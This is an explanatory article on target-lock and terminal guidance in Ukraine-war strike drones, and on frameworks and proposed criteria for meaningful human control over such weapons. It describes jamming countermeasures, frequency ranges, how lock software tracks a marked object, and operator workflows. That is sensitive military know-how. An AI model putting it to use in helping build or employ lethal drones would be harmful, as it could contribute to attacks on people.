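# Terminal guidance in Ukraine-war drones and the criteria for human control

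## What are these drones, and why did jamming lead to terminal guidance?

Small explosive drones have become the main strike weapon of the war that Russia began with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides to them. In most of these attacks, a pilot some kilometres away watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers by radio until the drone hits something. Radio is easy to jam, and both armies jam it constantly. Engineers have therefore added software, called terminal guidance or last-mile guidance, that steers the drone through the last part of its flight even if the pilot has lost contact.

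It also means that at the end of some attacks, the pilot can neither see what the drone is about to hit nor stop the drone. The United States has had a written policy since 2012 on how much of a strike a person has to control, and when. Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

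Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters descended from hobby racing machines. Their pilots wear goggles that show the view from a forward-facing camera. The usual type carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and flies straight into its target. This description comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) by Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian drones at CSIS, said at a public event that they cost $200 to $1,000 and usually have a range of five to 15 kilometres (CSIS transcript, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, 2025).

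A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. It generally flies further than an FPV drone and carries a bigger warhead. Russia's Lancet and KYB have ranges of about 15 to 70 kilometres, according to Samuel Bendett, who spoke about the Russian side at the same event. The distinction between loitering munitions and FPV drones is not clear-cut. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, describes FPV drones as miniature loitering munitions, but Jajcay says they can't really hover, fly slowly or linger.

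### From search to impact

A strike usually begins with a separate reconnaissance drone, which finds the target and keeps watching it. Molloy describes a Russian pairing in which a ZALA scout drone spots a Ukrainian gun after it fires, directs a Lancet onto the position, and stays overhead to film the result.

Attacking one target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming picture, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. After a request comes in, the team readies the drone and finds a free radio frequency, which can take half an hour on a crowded sector. The pilot then flies towards the target largely from memory of the terrain. Jajcay's team had drones with no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, which were left out to save money, so a navigator with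 access to the scout drone's video gave the pilot directions. Near the end, the pilot has to pick out the target in the goggles, line up and dive. In good conditions, the whole process took about 15 minutes from request to impact.

People make judgements at several points in an attack. The commander's decision comes before launch and needs no radio link to the drone, but the pilot needs a link to recognise the target and to be able to turn away at the last moment.

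### Where the link breaks

The link carries steering commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. It tends to fail on the final approach, because as an FPV drone drops towards a target at ground level, trees, buildings and folds in the terrain come between it and a pilot who may be ten kilometres away. A target behind a hill or a tall building may be out of reach altogether. As a crude workaround, Jajcay's team would climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum would carry it there after the signal was lost. This made strikes on a doorway or a cellar entrance much less accurate.

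Enemy jammers brought down 31 percent of the sorties in Jajcay's records, and interference from other drones and from Ukraine's own jammers each brought down about three percent. These figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and Jajcay thinks the losses to enemy jammers would have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying into known jamming. Even so, he judged FPV operations "effectively impossible" while enemy jammers were on.

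Jamming disrupts a drone's video more easily than its control link. *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen's account of a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, reports that the control links there had held up rather well against Russian jamming, but that analogue video is easy to detect and overpower. One engineer explained that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot by filling the goggles with static, and had little interest in seizing the drone.

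Digital video holds up better but arrives later. According to Schwennesen, the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide an attack. At 60 km/h, a speed that one of Molloy's interviewees gave for an attacking drone, the drone travels about 17 metres every second. It therefore covers 1.7 metres during a 100-millisecond delay and more than 30 during two seconds of static. With some luck, a pilot can fly that distance without a picture and still hit a parked lorry, but a moving one will probably have gone.

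Both sides first tried to keep their radio links working despite the jamming. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) recounts how jammers shrank during 2023 from truck-mounted complexes to personal devices weighing one to 30 kilograms. Drone makers responded by using more frequencies. Most FPV drones used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they were operating anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the jammers along the front could cover. Relay drones also help, because a transmitter in the air has line of sight over hills. None of these measures guarantees that the operator will still have a picture in the last few hundred metres before the target.

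### Cable or software

One way to avoid jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable from a spool as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video. Jammers cannot disrupt the signal, and the drone gives off no radio emissions for the enemy to detect. It can also go where radio does not reach, such as down a stairwell or into a tunnel, or land beside a road and wait for a vehicle. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact unless the cable breaks.

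However, the cable's weight reduces the payload a drone can carry, and the cable catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, one of Molloy's interviewees said, drones had to fly so slowly to protect the cable that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. A pilot cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle, and several operators Jajcay met resisted using cable drones at all. In 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. Range has grown quickly. Molloy puts the typical figure at 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50 and a reported Russian effort to reach 65.

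The jamming race seems to have continued after the cable was introduced, although Kostiuk and colleagues say the cable made it obsolete. One of Molloy's interviewees says that radio FPV drones still have a role. In June 2026, RBC-Ukraine described a new Russian video link at 3.3 gigahertz, a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover and that holds up better when a drone flies low on its final stretch.

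The other way to deal with jamming is to have the drone finish the attack by itself when the link fails. Ukrainian firms sell the equipment for this as an add-on module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, with a chip, embedded software and sometimes its own camera. The pilot usually flies the drone to the area and marks an object in the camera image, and the software then steers towards that object with or without a signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this equipment.

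Onboard guidance makes the pilot's job easier, and the drone doesn't have to carry a spool of cable. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas the basic Ukrainian drone pilots' course that Jajcay describes takes about five weeks. But the software is hard to write for a small, cheap chip, and Bondar called the cable a much simpler solution to the same problem. Fitting one Ukrainian kit, ZIR, to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. Fog, snow, darkness and camouflage limit what the camera can detect, and Ukrainian forces expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at a chosen spot.

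Of the two answers to jamming, a cable preserves human control by keeping the pilot connected until the end, while onboard guidance can remove the need for a pilot in the last part of the flight, when the target is closest and clearest.

### Three functions under one name

News reports and sales material tend to call any drone with such a module an "AI drone", which lumps together three functions.

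The first is navigation without satellite signals. Where jamming blocks GPS, as it does over much of the front, a drone can estimate its position by using its cameras to follow features on the ground. This guides the drone to an area or back home, and does not involve a target.

Target lock keeps the drone steering toward an object the operator has marked, even if the link is lost. The software follows a patch of the image from one frame to the next, without needing to classify it as a tank or a tractor.

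Automatic target recognition is software that finds and labels the types of object it was trained to recognize in the camera image. It can draw a box around a vehicle and let the pilot decide whether to attack. A designer can also connect its output directly to the steering, so that the drone attacks whatever matches. This makes the drone an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

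Published terms often blur these distinctions. CSIS notes that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. Bondar classes last-mile guidance as "autonomous navigation", so a claim about navigation may be about hitting targets. The ZIR kit combines recognition, lock and satellite-free navigation, so readers can't tell from its name alone which of these a crew has switched on.

Video evidence can mislead in the same way. When early clips of "automated" Ukrainian FPV drones appeared, The War Zone called the claims "a bit overblown". The clips showed drones holding their course after the link degraded. An ordinary autopilot can do this without tracking a target, though some form of terminal guidance was also possible. If the target is stationary, a drone tracking it looks much the same from outside as one simply flying straight.

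### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about such weapons usually focus on the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, it can attack without approval while a person watches and is able to stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no further intervention after activation. That last category matches the US definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive's categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

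*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". These labels then describe settings of the same machine, which can be changed by the operator or by enemy jamming.

Suppose a pilot marks a lorry from a kilometre away and the drone closes at 60 km/h, so it needs a minute to arrive. Ten seconds in, jamming cuts the link. Until then the pilot was plainly in the loop. For the other 50 seconds the pilot can't supervise the drone, or be "on the loop", in the sense set out by the International Committee of the Red Cross in a working paper for the UN talks on these weapons. Such supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link (ICRC (2019) also allows for physical controls, which are no use on a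 drone in flight). A scout drone overhead may still supply the awareness, and 50 seconds may be enough time, but the pilot no longer has a mechanism for intervening.

"Out of the loop" also fits badly, because a person did choose the lorry. US policy uses a separate term, semi-autonomous weapon, for one that engages only targets a person has selected, even if it homes on them by itself. Losing the power to stop an attack does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, since a mortar crew cannot recall a shell either. But unlike a shell, whose path is fixed at firing, the drone keeps correcting its course from the camera picture. If the lorry passes close to a bus, only the software can distinguish between them.

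The CSIS study has this difficulty but does not mention it. It describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop because operators can override the autonomous functions. It also lists as a benefit that a drone keeps its lock after the operator's signal has been jammed, when the operator can no longer override it.

### From 2022 to 2026

Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of frontline drones into eight phases between 2022 and 2025. With some dates from elsewhere, the sequence runs roughly like this:

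- 2022: Ukrainian troops use DJI Mavic quadcopters to find Russian columns, and Russia responds with truck-mounted jammers. Ukrainian developers try out fibre-optic drones but cannot yet produce them at scale.
- 2023: FPV drones arrive as strike weapons early in the year. Russia's Lancet-3 hunts Ukrainian artillery.
- 2024: On 7 March the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov documents a Russian fibre-optic FPV drone. Ukrainian forces begin buying AI-enhanced drones in quantity.
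- 2025: Automatic target acquisition reaches the front. On 1 June Ukraine's security service attacks deep inside Russia in Operation Spider's Web, with AI-enabled drones among those it used, according to Euromaidan Press (2025).
- 2026: CSIS names Russia's V2U as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on board a drone. On 5 June a US presidential memorandum orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

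## What do human control criteria ask of a weapon?

A pilot who marks a lorry and then loses the link to the drone has controlled only part of the attack. Since 2014 diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued over which parts a person has to control, mostly at meetings in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on there. Several published frameworks propose criteria for it, and the Pentagon's policy uses different wording.

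All the criteria start from the idea that people, not machines, remain responsible for the use of force. US policy sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Researchers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, put more weight on whether the user could foresee what the weapon would do. A drone can do well on one test and badly on the other.

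### Who selected the target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds only the US armed forces, but its definitions are the most precise available. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator supervises it and can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

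A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track candidates, point them out, time the shot and home in by itself, provided the operator decides which to attack. The category also includes fire-and-forget missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The operator selects that target before the seeker has detected it, so whether the missile engages the chosen target depends on the crew's aim and timing.

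The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided munitions as an example. It therefore seems not to cover an FPV drone that a pilot steers by radio or cable all the way to impact. The drone would come under the directive once it had target lock.

The level of scrutiny depends on the weapon's modes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though there are exceptions, including supervised defences against incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review only if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. A guidance module with both a lock mode and a mode that selects targets itself would need the review even if crews only ever used the lock.

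The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but gives no measure of "appropriate". A more concrete requirement is that a weapon complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, and a drone that has lost its link to the operator can only break off.

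These definitions date from January 2023, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a limited revision. A revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although a Pentagon official said a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

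The ICRC draws the line in much the same place but defines it by what triggers the strike. In its May 2021 position, an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a set of features used to identify targets, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

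The ICRC's legal paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) adds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and it leaves such weapons out of its analysis. Excluding them is reasonable if the lock stays on the object the pilot marked. If the lock slips onto another vehicle, the drone attacks something nobody selected, and neither the US definition nor the ICRC's directly addresses that case.

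Selection also comes in degrees. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, describe four arrangements, building on work by Daniele Amoroso and others:

1. The user deliberates about a target before every use of force.
2. The weapon offers a list of targets and the user chooses from it.
3. The weapon selects a target and the user has to approve it.
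4. The weapon selects and attacks unless the user vetoes it.

Only the last arrangement is openly autonomous. But according to the report, if the user in arrangement 2 or 3 approves the machine's choice without assessing it, the weapon could be an autonomous one presented as remote-controlled. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what the user saw and how long they had to look at it.

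### Whether the user could foresee the result

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016, reflects the same worry about rubber-stamping. It starts from the premises that people broadly regard a machine that applies force without any human control as unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue without understanding the situation isn't really in control.

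Moyes runs Article 36, a British non-profit. It shares its name with the treaty article that requires weapons reviews, in which states check whether new weapons are lawful. The group's own paper (Article 36, 2016) draws on his work with Roff.

Roff and Moyes name four elements of control, one of which is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. They say reliable technology should, among other things, fail gracefully, and transparent technology should let the user find out what it is doing and why. They want interfaces "designed for the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab".

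The user also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. Even when a weapon works well, its user needs other sources to know who lives near the target. Commanders are less able to predict outcomes when a weapon is less predictable, its surroundings are more complex, or it operates over a wider area or for longer.

Roff and Moyes's third element is timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention. A person has to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and it must be possible to intervene afterwards. They allow another system or process to intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. The last element is accountability, which extends beyond the person at the controls to the organisations that produced the system. Roff and Moyes say that how much of each element is sufficient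 is a political choice.

Boulanin and colleagues boil their own account down to two requirements. The user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in the place where it will be used, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force. They then list three kinds of measure that help:

- Limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it operates, the effects of its warhead, and a fail-safe that stops it or sends it home.
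- Controls on the surroundings, such as exclusion zones, barriers and warnings that keep civilians away.
- Controls through the user, who supervises the weapon and can intervene.

At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, participants tried these measures on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination suited every case. Where one kind of measure is weak, the others have to compensate, and the report applies this to jamming. Users who face a capable enemy have to plan for losing the link, so they need a fail-safe mechanism and tighter restrictions on the weapon itself, for example on its targets. The report appeared two years before the full-scale invasion, but its advice on jamming comes closer to the FPV pilot's problem than anything in the other frameworks.

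The ICRC wants to turn similar ideas into binding law. Its 2021 position calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them, along with arrangements for human supervision and deactivation. ICRC (2026) repeated the calls for both bans and for limits on other autonomous weapons.

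The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. Software that matches shapes cannot reliably detect changes in the legal status of other targets. An ordinary lorry is a lawful target only if its use makes it one, and that can change between activation and impact. A person's status can change within seconds, when a soldier is wounded or surrenders.

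In the case of the lorry and the passing bus, the drone counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target, but the strike may not meet the foreseeability criterion. Whether the pilot had reasonable certainty about the effects depends on how well they knew how the lock behaves when one vehicle passes another, and on what they knew about traffic on that road during the 50 seconds without a link.

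Conversely, if a navy sends a radar-hunting weapon over a stretch of sea that it has reliably closed to civilian ships, the user may have a very good idea of what the weapon will hit even though nobody picks the individual radar.

### The single attack and the process around it

Designers decide much of a drone's behaviour long before a pilot switches it on. Should an assessment of human control cover only the attack, or also the design decisions?

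Roff and Moyes say that control has to be built in before the fighting, exercised during it, and backed by accountability afterwards. They argue that the law requires human judgement about each attack, so control has to exist at the tactical level. A general's order to clear a district of enemy vehicles would not count as control over each strike, and a weapon would not be allowed to move from one attack to the next without a human order. They admit that this is difficult to apply because the law does not define in practical terms how long an attack can last or how far apart its targets can be.

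In its 2025 paper, the ICRC says that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the moment from which the weapon needs no more human input to select and engage targets. Users then have to judge in advance every strike that might follow, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC acknowledges that others read the law differently. Its analysis does not cover a drone that stays on a target its pilot has locked, but the reasoning carries over easily enough. Once the pilot can no longer intervene, the judgement they have already made has to remain valid until impact.

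Boulanin and colleagues follow a weapon from the first studies through development, acquisition and deployment to the review of its effects after use. They warn against treating these phases as equally important. Human involvement at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use, because no one can judge the particular attack before then. By contrast, most of the US Department of Defense's requirements concern design, testing, training and approval, though it also requires those who operate the weapons to take care and comply with the law of war.

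*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, goes furthest in treating control as a property of the whole process. It sets two conditions. The tracking condition, which is unrelated to the image tracking in a guidance module, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. If the lorry turns out to be an ambulance, a system that meets this condition turns away, whether the pilot or the software makes the correction.

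The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and recognized their own moral responsibility for its effects. On this account, a designer with no access to the controls may contribute to meaningful control, while a badly trained pilot operating them may contribute very little. The theory is attractive but hard for outsiders to apply, because it depends on what particular people understood at the time.

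In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) distinguish a situational dimension of control, which concerns when and where force is used, from a decision-making dimension, which concerns how people control specific targeting decisions. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions to see how automation has affected both.

Bode and Watts write that armed forces have been adding sensor-based targeting to weapons for decades, and in doing so have set precedents for acceptable control that nobody openly debated. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new standards draw on existing practice. If Bode and Watts are right, some of that practice allows too little human control, and a checklist based on it could do the same.

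### The weapons behind the criteria

The usual examples in this debate are a few older weapons. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air defences by homing on their radar signals. Analysts often describe it as an autonomous weapon, and Bode and Watts contrast it with newer munitions whose makers advertise a human in the loop, though they note that it's unclear whether anyone has used Harpy in an autonomous mode. Phalanx, a US naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is a close-in weapon system, a class the ICRC counts among autonomous weapons already in service. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, can use its own radar to find and select a vehicle within an area the crew has chosen. Stop Killer Robots' *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, the briefing by Roff and Moyes, includes a spreadsheet that covers a wider range of such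 systems and their developers.

### Seven criteria

The seven criteria below are this reference's working list, and no government or organisation has adopted them. They turn the frameworks into questions that someone outside the armed forces might be able to answer about a particular drone. Applying them to target lock extends the ICRC's limits beyond the weapons they were meant for. Roff and Moyes's elements are easier to extend because they began as an account of control over technology in general. The US directive already covers semi-autonomous weapons.

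*Human choice of target* means that a person chose the particular object before the weapon committed to attacking it. This criterion comes from the US definitions and the ICRC's account of what triggers a strike. The four arrangements in Boulanin and colleagues provide the intermediate steps.

*Understanding of the weapon* combines Roff and Moyes's call for predictable, transparent technology with the ICRC's objection to weapons that people can't predict or explain. According to Boulanin and colleagues, crews need to know enough to predict what the weapon will do in the circumstances at hand, and their training should include its limitations and unusual cases. Crews don't need to know how the software works inside. The US directive adds that the interface should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

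*Knowledge of the scene* covers the target and whatever else is near it. Roff and Moyes call this "context", and it is part of what Bode and Watts call the situational dimension. It goes out of date, so a scout drone's good picture of a busy road may be of little use ten minutes later.

*Limits on area and time* appear in the ICRC's position, in the SIPRI and ICRC report and in the US directive. They matter most for weapons that search, since a longer search over more ground gives the weapon more chances to encounter something its user didn't expect. Measures that keep civilians out of the area, such as fences, also count as such limits, although a drone crew can hardly put them in place around a road it is attacking behind enemy lines.

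*Limits on target type* come from the ICRC and from Boulanin and colleagues. Roff and Moyes have no separate element for them. The limit may be in the software, which might recognise only tanks, or in the crew's orders. Software limits are easier to verify in principle, but they are only as reliable as the software's target recognition.

*Ability to abort* is in every framework that deals with the moment of use, but Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by a machine, whereas the ICRC asks for human supervision. This report gives full marks only if a human can abort, because an automatic fail-safe can't respond to situations its designers didn't think of.

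Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here *N<sub>v</sub>* is the number of vehicles, *N<sub>p</sub>* is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, which matches the low end of the CSIS figure for an FPV team. The formula does not account for whether those people still have a working link.

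The *accountability* criterion comes from Roff and Moyes and from the tracing condition. The ICRC's 2025 paper does not cover it. An investigator would need to establish who ordered the attack, who marked the target, and who supplied or altered the software. The commander's name alone would not show who supplied or altered the software.

### Four grades

Each criterion can be met, partly met, not met or not knowable. The table gives the evidence that would support each grade.

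| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not knowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice of target | A person marks the specific object before the weapon commits to it | A person approves the software's choice with little time or a poor picture | The software chooses an object that fits its target profile | Accounts conflict over whether a person or the software chose |
| Understanding of the weapon | Trained crews can predict its behaviour, and independent tests bear them out | Crews know its common failures from experience, without systematic tests | It regularly surprises its own users | No tests, training material or crew accounts are public |
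| Knowledge of the scene | The user sees the target and its surroundings until impact, or very nearly | The user has a current view when choosing the target but loses it during the attack | The user has no current view when starting the attack | No footage or testimony shows what the user could see |
| Limits on area and time | The user sets tight limits and the weapon enforces them | Only battery life, range or the crew's orders limit it | It can search widely or wait for long periods without a limit set by the user | Its search area and running time are secret or disputed |
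| Limits on target type | The weapon reliably engages only objects that are military by nature | Orders restrict the targets, but the weapon would attack others | Neither software nor orders exclude people or civilian objects | Neither the target classes nor the orders are public |
| Ability to abort | A person can call off the attack until just before impact | A person can do so for part of the attack, or only an automatic fail-safe can | Nothing can stop it once the attack has begun | No reliable account shows whether the abort function works in use |
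| Accountability | Records identify those who ordered the attack, marked the target and supplied the software, and an authority can act on them | Records identify some of these people | Nobody could reconstruct who was responsible | Whether such records exist is secret |

Some of these boundaries require judgement. For example, "very nearly" until impact might mean half a second on an empty field and less beside a school. A manufacturer's claim that nobody outside the company has checked is not enough to mark any row "met".

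Each grade applies to one configuration (airframe, guidance module, software version and selected mode) in one situation. A drone needs separate grades for before and after link loss, because the pilot can see and abort only while the link works.

A grade of "not knowable" means that public evidence can't settle whether a weapon meets the criterion. An army may keep excellent strike records but not release them. Bode and Watts had this difficulty throughout their study, and concluded that open sources put basic limits on what anyone can say about the quality of human control over loitering munitions. A weapon with several "not knowable" grades may be under tight control or almost none.

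Adding the grades into a single score would be a mistake. Boulanin and colleagues allow a strong measure to make up for a weak one, but how far it can do so depends on the place and the target. The criteria also overlap. A jammed link can lower the grades for both knowledge of the scene and the ability to abort, so a total would count it twice.

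## How does target lock work, and what does the operator still do?

With target lock, a person picks the target and software steers the drone to it. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, citing Business Insider, reports that former Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko finds it useful because pilots often lose the signal just before impact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers describe the same arrangement for a light attack drone called Tyuvik, whose operators determine the target before the drone strikes by itself. How much control the operator keeps depends on what happens between the choice of target and the impact, and on when the link fails.

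### One attack, in order

Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system, is among the most widely used. The pilot flies the drone to the target area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen. If jamming interferes on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. Cruise mode has no target, so the attack can't go ahead until the pilot has video again.

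The pilot then searches the video for the target. At this stage the pilot can still change any decision, including whether to attack, but the video may be out of date. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, far longer than those Schwennesen heard about.

Next, the pilot marks the object. The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes a guidance module called TFL-1, demonstrated its system to CSIS with a moving lorry. The pilot found the lorry in the enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry, and the onboard computer took over the steering.

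Marking a target can take only seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone. At 0:56 in the clip, the display shows the drone waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 1:02 the drone has a lock, and the on-screen message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot may have studied the target for much longer than those six seconds, and this is only one clip.

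When a pilot marks a lorry, the tracker receives only a position in the image, even if the pilot chose the lorry because a scout drone filmed soldiers unloading shells from it.

The software stores a description of how the object looks in the marked part of the image. In each new frame, it finds the area that most closely matches this description and moves the square there. It may also update the description, since the object grows and changes shape in the picture as the drone approaches. In the system that The Fourth Law demonstrated, a second algorithm flies the drone and corrects its course to keep it heading for the object. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes such software as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly. He adds that it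 does not understand the situation the way an operator does.

While the video lasts, the pilot can see whether the square is still on the right object. With VGI-9, the pilot can also nudge the drone with the control stick, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. CSIS says in general terms that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but its step-by-step account of VGI-9 includes only these small corrections after the lock. CSIS does not say whether the pilot can cancel the attack and fly the drone away.

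When the link then fails, the pilot's control signal and the drone's video may not drop out together. In the intercepted clip, the drone's display shows several losses of the pilot's signal early in the flight. The drone must still have been transmitting video, because the warnings were recorded. A pilot might then be able to watch the drone's video but not steer. If the video fails first, which Schwennesen's account suggests is more common, the pilot may still be able to send commands but has no picture to base them on.

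With both halves gone, the drone keeps comparing frames and correcting its course until it hits something. CSIS, which elsewhere calls Ukrainian practice human-in-the-loop, writes that a drone in this phase "proceeds without a human in the loop".

### A patch, a type or a list of suggestions

Products that offer target lock differ in what their software can recognise, and therefore in how much the pilot has to work out alone.

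The simplest design only follows a patch of the image. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. It works on anything the pilot can mark, and the article's examples are a soldier, a bunker and an air defence launcher. It never suggests a target, so the choice is entirely the pilot's.

A more elaborate design adds a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise certain types of object. The pilot still marks the target, and the network helps the tracker stay on it, as in The Fourth Law's TFL-1. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that his module identifies a particular vehicle, tracks its boundaries and flies at the middle. He said other trackers follow "a group of pixels" that may not stay near the centre of the vehicle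 as the drone closes in. The company also claims that the module can determine the type of a moving or stationary target and reach its centre despite obstacles, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones has attracted funding*.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists three modes for TFL-1: green for manual tracking, red for "AI targeting" and blue for a neural-network mode suited to armoured vehicles. The description is too short to assess the modes, because "AI targeting" could mean that the software finds the target or only that it follows one. The second reading seems more likely, since The Fourth Law told CSIS for its March 2025 study that automatic targeting was a separate technology, still in testing.

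Recognising a type of object does not establish whether it is a lawful target. The second Kyiv Independent article says that TFL-1's networks "identify Russian targets", but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that the problem of distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". She attributes part of the difficulty to training data, most of which comes from cheap analogue cameras. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan, 2025) reports that drones with TFL-1 can strike personnel as well as equipment, so the pilot has to make these distinctions.

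In the third design, automatic target recognition proposes targets before the pilot has marked anything. The Bumblebee, an American quadcopter, works this way, according to a source close to its maker, Perennial Autonomy. The source said the software identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). The source also said the company does not support fully autonomous selection or engagement and built the drone accordingly. This statement of company policy doesn't show how crews use the drone.

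Perennial Autonomy also makes the Hornet, a fixed-wing strike drone with a 2.2-metre wingspan that Ukrainian crews use against supply lorries far behind the front. In *American Hornet*, which draws largely on Russian examinations of wreckage and on media reports, Shumlianskyi (2026) writes that on-screen prompts show the operator what types of object the software has detected, and the operator then decides which to attack. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026), who spent several days with a Hornet crew from Ukraine's Omega special forces, describes the operator giving a "confirm" command and placing a cursor over the vehicle, after which the drone locks on and guides itself to impact.

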